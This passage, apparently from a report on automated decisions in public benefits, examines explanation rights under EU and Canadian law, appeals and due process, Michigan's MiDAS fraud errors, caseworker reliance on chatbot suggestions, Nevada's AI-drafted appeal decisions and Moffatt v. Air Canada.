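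The record needs a copy or fixed version of each source. If it contained only a link to the live pay database, a correction in June would change the apparent basis of a decision made in March. Copies can contain private medical information, as a hospital letter does, and fewer people should have access to these than to the rest of the record.

It is hardest to tell from a record whether the rule was right, but some fields help. A lawyer can start with the link to the regulation. The approved reading shows who interpreted "good cause" and when. If a court later rejects that reading, the office can search the field to find every household the reading affected.

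### Legal duties to explain

European law already gives some people a right to reasons for automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet didn't adequately explain the assessment, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court ruled on February 27, 2025 that under the GDPR, a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

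Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

Encoded rules suit this kind of explanation well. If the caseworker had rejected good cause and the March household had lost its benefits, the program could work out that a report by March 13 would have prevented the loss. To explain the agent's part in the same way, the office would have to change the hospital dates, rerun the case many times and report how the results tended to change. The words "actually applied" may also be a problem for agents, because an office that sends out the model's written reason can't be sure that it describes what produced the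 decision. The ruling concerned a credit score, so it is unclear how courts will treat a language model's reasons.

The GDPR right generally covers decisions made by automated means alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends to decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a person's right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it will probably matter most when a caseworker approves an agent's recommendation.

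Article 86 took effect on August 2, 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. But the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect. For the Annex III list, which includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay, it acknowledged in slides reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that Article 86 might formally apply, but without "practical effect".

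Some people will have to wait longer for this right. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a high-risk system already in service before December 2027 is generally exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It is also unclear how far the right will cover encoded rules, because the Act's preamble excludes programs that only execute rules written entirely by people, while the Omnibus lists "expert and knowledge-based systems" among types of AI.

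*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should also shape what counts as "meaningful" under Article 86. BEUC wants official guidelines, and wants organizations to explain decisions without being asked, because it fears the right will otherwise become a formality. That fear seems reasonable, because an organization could send everyone the same standard paragraph about the AI's "role".

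Canada has had a similarly vague duty for longer. In 2019 it introduced one of the first binding rules on automated decisions in government, according to Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) in *Canada Trends and Developments*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to tell people beforehand that a system will make all or part of a decision, and afterwards to give them a "meaningful explanation" of how and why it was made. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that partial automation counts and includes benefit applications among its examples, so an agent that only helped a caseworker decide could trigger the duty.

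The government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found the approach "lacking" because it wasn't clear what made an explanation meaningful. The government has since amended the directive. None of these laws binds a SNAP office in the United States, but they suggest a practical test for the March record, which is whether someone who had lost benefits could tell from the notice which fact or rule to dispute. "Your household did not meet program requirements" would fail that test. A notice would pass if it gave the $1,500 limit, the March 13 deadline, how good cause was interpreted and the hospital dates, all of which the office could fill in directly from the record.

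## Human review and appeals

Suppose the caseworker in the March case had rejected good cause, and the office had sent the household a notice that its benefits would stop. The household could challenge the decision, first inside the agency and later before an independent official. An appeal can correct a mistake that every earlier check missed, but only if the person affected recognizes the mistake and objects in time.

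### From the notice to a tribunal

A household usually has only the notice to help it understand the agency's decision. In California, the notice is often the only public explanation of how the agency applied the rules, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of SNAP applicants, found that people struggled to check how an agency had calculated their benefits or to understand their appeal rights, including the right to challenge an approved amount.

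Under the federal SNAP regulations, a household generally has 90 days to request a hearing. If it requests one before its benefits stop, they normally continue until the decision, but the household has to repay them if it loses. The office can offer an informal conference, where a supervisor rereads the file. In the March case, a supervisor might notice that the hospital stay covered the deadline and reverse the decision that day. Otherwise, a hearing official who took no part in the original decision considers the household's evidence, and the state has 60 days from the request to issue a ruling. A household that loses can go to court.

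The people who can change the household's outcome are mostly not the people who can change the rule:

| Who | Can they change this outcome? | Can they change the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | Yes | No |
| Hearing official | Yes | No, but they must follow federal law if the manual contradicts it |
| Court | Yes, or it can order a new decision | It can declare the rule unlawful |
| State policy unit | Not usually | Yes, within federal law |
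| Programmers and agent developers | No | No, though they control how the software applies it |

If the hearing official decides that good cause covers the four days after the hospital discharge, this household keeps its benefits. But that decision doesn't change the manual, the code or the agent's instructions, so the next household in the same position may lose its benefits.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution required New York to offer people a hearing before it stopped their welfare payments, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. Recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and they must be allowed to present evidence in person, question opposing witnesses, and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide using only the law and the evidence from the hearing, and must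 explain the decision.

The court later limited this right. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits, which don't depend on financial need, before a full hearing if one was available afterwards. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest, including cost.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

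Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when notice fails. In October 2013, its $47 million system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), began deciding fraud cases by itself. It also searched six years of earlier claims, so some accusations concerned benefits from as far back as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

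When claimants' reports conflicted with other records, MiDAS sent them a questionnaire. According to the claimants' account, summarized by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the form asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, but it didn't explain why they were under suspicion. They had ten days to answer. Many never saw the form because the agency had posted it to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply, the program found that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the original sum.

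Michigan's state auditor found in 2016 that the state's unemployment agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Even a timely appeal didn't always protect people. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency sent Grant Bauserman two notices on December 3, 2014, claiming that he had been ineligible for benefits and had misled it. The agency demanded $19,910. Bauserman protested online, and the agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, before anyone had resolved the protest, the agency took his tax refund. It eventually reviewed the information he had submitted, declared both findings void on September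 30, almost ten months after the notices, and later returned the money.

The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and began to review the old ones. News reports give several error rates for MiDAS, and they differ mainly because they cover different groups of cases:

| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First review, 2016: computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
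| Progress report, May 2017: some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final review, 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, 2017: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, 2017: both groups together | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The best-known figure, 93%, comes from the first row. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, but the agency had reviewed fewer than half of them by then, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final review is a better guide because it covered every unappealed fraud penalty the agency imposed during the period. In that review, the error rate for decisions made by the computer alone was 85%.

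Some people whose cases were reversed may still have owed money for honest overpayments, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency first checked whether it had overpaid someone and then whether that person had tried to commit fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work, so it had little reason to exaggerate the errors.

Findings that involved an investigator were still wrong 44% of the time. The comparison with 85% is rough because the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. Staff repeatedly missed one mistake, the agency's averaging of quarterly wages. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 batch to this averaging. Robodebt made the same mistake with annual figures.

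The Unemployment Insurance Agency said it would refund $20.8 million, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. The agency announced the settlement of a federal lawsuit in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The settlement put into writing the reforms the agency had made since 2015.

Bauserman sought damages in a separate class action, since a refund doesn't compensate people for months without the money. A lower court dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that the plaintiffs had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that Bauserman had sued in time, because the six-month deadline started when the agency took the money, not when it sent the notice. In July 2022 the court held that people can sue the state for damages over a violation of their constitutional right to due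 process if no other adequate remedy exists. The vote was 4–3, and about 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy.

The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. The state settled that fall for $20 million. It also hired Deloitte, which built Tennessee's TEDS, to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

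### Why reversal rates mislead

The share of appeals that succeed, or reversal rate, depends on who appeals as well as on how many decisions are wrong, as it did in Tennessee. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of a system's error rate. In the following invented example, two offices each stop benefits for 10,000 households, and every hearing reaches the right answer.

| | Office A | Office B |
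| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 (10%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 60 | 20 |
| Correct decisions appealed | 90 | 80 |
| Reversal rate | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Wrong decisions never corrected | 940 | 2,980 |

Office B makes three times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is half as high. Perhaps its notices are so vague that people with a good case can't tell that the office made a mistake. If Office B improved its notices, more of the people it had wrongly refused would appeal and win, so its reversal rate would rise. A manager who wanted a low reversal rate would have a reason not to improve them.

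In general, if *e* is the error rate, *w* is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *r* is the share of correct decisions that they appeal, then

> reversal rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

The overturn rate on appeal equals the error rate only if people appeal wrong and correct decisions equally often. Reviewers who hear appeals also make mistakes, which distorts the overturn rate further.

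In Michigan, the auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, which is the source of another common figure, a 92% error rate. The later review of people who had not appealed found an error rate of 70%. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so an agency that corrected findings only on appeal would have left nearly 44,000 wrong findings in place.

A random sample gives a much better estimate. If Office A had experienced staff re-decide 200 randomly chosen refusals, they would find about 20 errors, and the estimate would usually be within about four percentage points of the truth. In unemployment programs, state and federal teams already review a random selection of eligibility decisions every quarter, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an error rate of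 44% for SNAP denials. The federal measure behind such figures counts procedural faults, such as a defective notice, as well as wrong outcomes, so the 44% figure doesn't mean that this share of the households was eligible.

### Whether reviewers catch a wrong answer

Agencies that use language models usually promise that a person will check the output. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles do this. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown ran the trial with Nava, a company that had built a benefits chatbot. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide cases.

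Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that federal quality reviews had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 worked without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared correct and incorrect suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

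Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own and about 70% with suggestions from chatbots. With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, they reached 76%, far below what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one:

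| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 questions | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Caseworkers answered three-quarters of the easy questions correctly without help, but fewer than a third when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so that figure is uncertain. Across all 35, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than they would have by guessing.

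They also couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which is practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, the suggestions had no citations, and 37% of the participants failed a demanding attention check. A hearing official with the manual and the case file should therefore catch more errors. But an official with a long queue may not open either one, and the trial suggests that they won't judge the tool's reliability well enough to know when they need to.

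Nava's real chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right. When researchers also asked 89 questions in open-ended form, its accuracy on them fell from 85% to 76%. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, a relative increase similar to the trial's 21-point rise from a base of 49%.

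Nava also ran a pilot in which 61 caseworkers at six Los Angeles organizations could use the live chatbot for 14 weeks. The pilot measured use and satisfaction, and its results should not be combined with the trial's. About 65% of the caseworkers tried the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. Evidence that it reduced their burden was inconclusive. Nava PBC reports that some people stopped using it because they forgot it existed, while others preferred official websites or feared that the rules in its answers were out of date. They wanted every answer to show when it was last updated, which would be easy to add if the manual's passages have dates.

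Magesh and colleagues tested a language model that suggested topics and drafted follow-up questions for unemployment staff in Colorado. Staff there often have to send such questions to a worker and a former employer who disagree about why a job ended. Eight staff members worked on old claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others, and the state's quality reviewers compared the results without knowing which had been produced with the model.

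The staff in the trial wrote equally good questions with and without the model, and using it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Without that comparison, an agency might well have bought the tool, because all eight found it useful and reviewers tended to prefer its unedited questions to those that staff had originally sent. The staff in the trial may have been unusually skilled, or had more time and a clearer view of the file than they do at work. The model seemed to help two of them, whose unaided questions had been weaker. It was also small enough to run on the state's own servers, and a stronger model might help more.

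### When checking makes things worse

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong draft or changing a correct one. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 decisions, and reviewers catch half of its errors but wrongly change 3% of its correct drafts:

| Correct drafts | Errors before review | Errors reviewers miss | Errors reviewers add | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
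| 970 | 30 | 15 | 29 | 44 |

Review helps the weaker tool but adds errors to the better one. The rates in this example are invented, but Gosciak and colleagues saw both kinds of mistake. An organization can measure its own rates by mixing drafts that contain known errors into reviewers' work and counting how many errors they catch before any decision goes out. It can also ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the draft. If they disagree with the draft much more often on those cases, they are probably deferring to the tool when they see the draft first.

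An agency may need human review even when it adds errors. The law may require a human decision, and a person can hear an applicant's explanation or notice that a rule seems unlawful. These are reasons for reviewers to spend their time on contested facts and on judgments such as whether an applicant had good cause, and to leave the arithmetic to code.

### Nevada's appeal decisions

Nevada uses a language model in unemployment appeals. Its employment agency, DETR, began working with Google in September 2023, when thousands of people were waiting for appeals. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the state official who decides the appeal, called a referee, holds the hearing over Zoom, and software transcribes it. The model receives the transcript and the case documents. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed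 Workers Get Benefits*, it can also retrieve passages from a collection of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. It then drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim.

The referee is supposed to check the model's findings and the law it cites. The referee then signs the decision, or revises it if they disagree. The agency investigates any difference between the model's version and the referee's.

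The launch took much longer than DETR expected. The state approved the contract in August 2024 and hoped to start within months, but the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and didn't use all the documents from a hearing. DETR's director says both problems are now fixed. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency would start using the tool within weeks. The agency had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million price.

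*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent by human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, says that DETR has since rolled out the tool. The column gives no results from live appeals. Driscoll objects that claimants can't opt out and may not know that a model drafted their decision.

Nevada DETR credited the tool with cutting decision times by up to 75% and making decisions significantly more consistent in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025). The entry predates the launch, so these results presumably come from testing. The model can draft a ruling in five minutes, but the referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the model, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool could save a lot of time on complicated appeals and none on simple ones. The backlog also shrank without the tool, from more than 40,000 appeals in 2023 to fewer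 than 5,000 by the fall of 2024, by the director's count.

Google's contract requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. If nine out of ten appeals should fail, a tool that rejected every appeal would meet that target while wrongly rejecting every claimant who should win. DETR would learn more if it reported error rates separately for claimants who should win and those who should lose.

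A wrong draft is also harder to correct at this stage than earlier. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a district court can't replace a referee's view of the facts with its own. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the decision, the court may have to accept the invented fact. A simple safeguard would be to link every factual finding in the draft to a line of the transcript or a page of evidence, and make the referee confirm each link. This would also help meet *Goldberg*'s requirement that the decision rest on evidence from the hearing.

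Other bodies use AI in more limited ways. The US Social Security Administration uses it to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review, according to Magesh and colleagues. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that people won't know whether it is reviewing their case. Flagging errors seems less risky than drafting decisions, because a false alarm mostly wastes staff time and a missed error leaves the decision as it was.

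### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

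Adding a person who approves everything doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case didn't involve a language model, but by the same reasoning an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. An office's records of how often staff depart from the recommendations, and why, could become important evidence.

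*Goldberg* requires a hearing whether a person or a machine made the original decision, but it protects people only against the government. A customer or employee of a private US company has to rely on a contract, consumer or employment law, or an appeal procedure in the company's manual.

### When a company's chatbot misstates its policy

Private companies can be liable for what their software tells people about a policy, even if the written policy is correct. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

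In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

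The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal received no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case offers little guidance on language models in particular. The tribunal's reasoning still applies naturally to an agent that explains a manual to customers. A link to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada. The ruling left the bereavement policy unchanged and compensated only Moffatt. If the chatbot had given other travelers the same answer, the airline would have had to search its conversation logs to find them.

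### After a successful appeal

An organization that loses an appeal should find out why the original decision was wrong before it closes the file. The reason determines what needs correcting and which other people may have the same problem. If the March household won its hearing, the possibilities would include these:

| Why the decision was wrong | What to correct | Which other cases to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
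| The caseworker overlooked the hospital letter | The caseworker's training or workload | A sample of that caseworker's refusals |
| The income belonged to another household | The record and the process that created it | Records from the same source or data transfer |
| The code started the ten days too early | The code | Every late report since that version went live |
| The agent didn't retrieve a memo on hospital stays | The search index or the agent's prompt | Cases with a hospital stay and no sign of the memo in the log |
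| The manual is stricter than the regulation | The manual, then the code and the prompt | Every refusal under that paragraph |

The office can find most of these cases by searching its decision records. A language model could help search the letters and notes for details that have no field in those records, such as a hospital stay. People should check the matches, because a model may miss a household that describes the same situation differently.

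If an appeal shows that the manual is wrong, the policy owner has to correct it first, or staff will repeat the mistake when they reopen the affected cases. Programmers and agent developers can then update their systems, add the appealed case to the test suite, and rerun old cases to see whose results change. An agent should not on its own store the hearing official's ruling as a general rule, since the ruling may depend on facts particular to that household. If the agency thinks the official misread the law, it can appeal where the law allows. It shouldn't comply in that one case and keep deciding others the old way, as Australia's government did after tribunals rejected Robodebt debts.

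The agency should then reopen the affected cases itself. Tennessee relied on wrongly merged families to appeal or apply again, though many may not have known to do so. Michigan eventually did better by reviewing the cases of tens of thousands of people who had never appealed, but it finished two years after it stopped the automated findings. By then, people had lost wages and tax refunds.

Office A, in the earlier example, corrected 60 of its 1,000 wrong decisions through appeals. Suppose one faulty paragraph of the manual caused 600 of the 1,000 errors, including 40 of the 60 that were corrected. One search for refusals under that paragraph could restore benefits to the other 560 households without any of them having to appeal.
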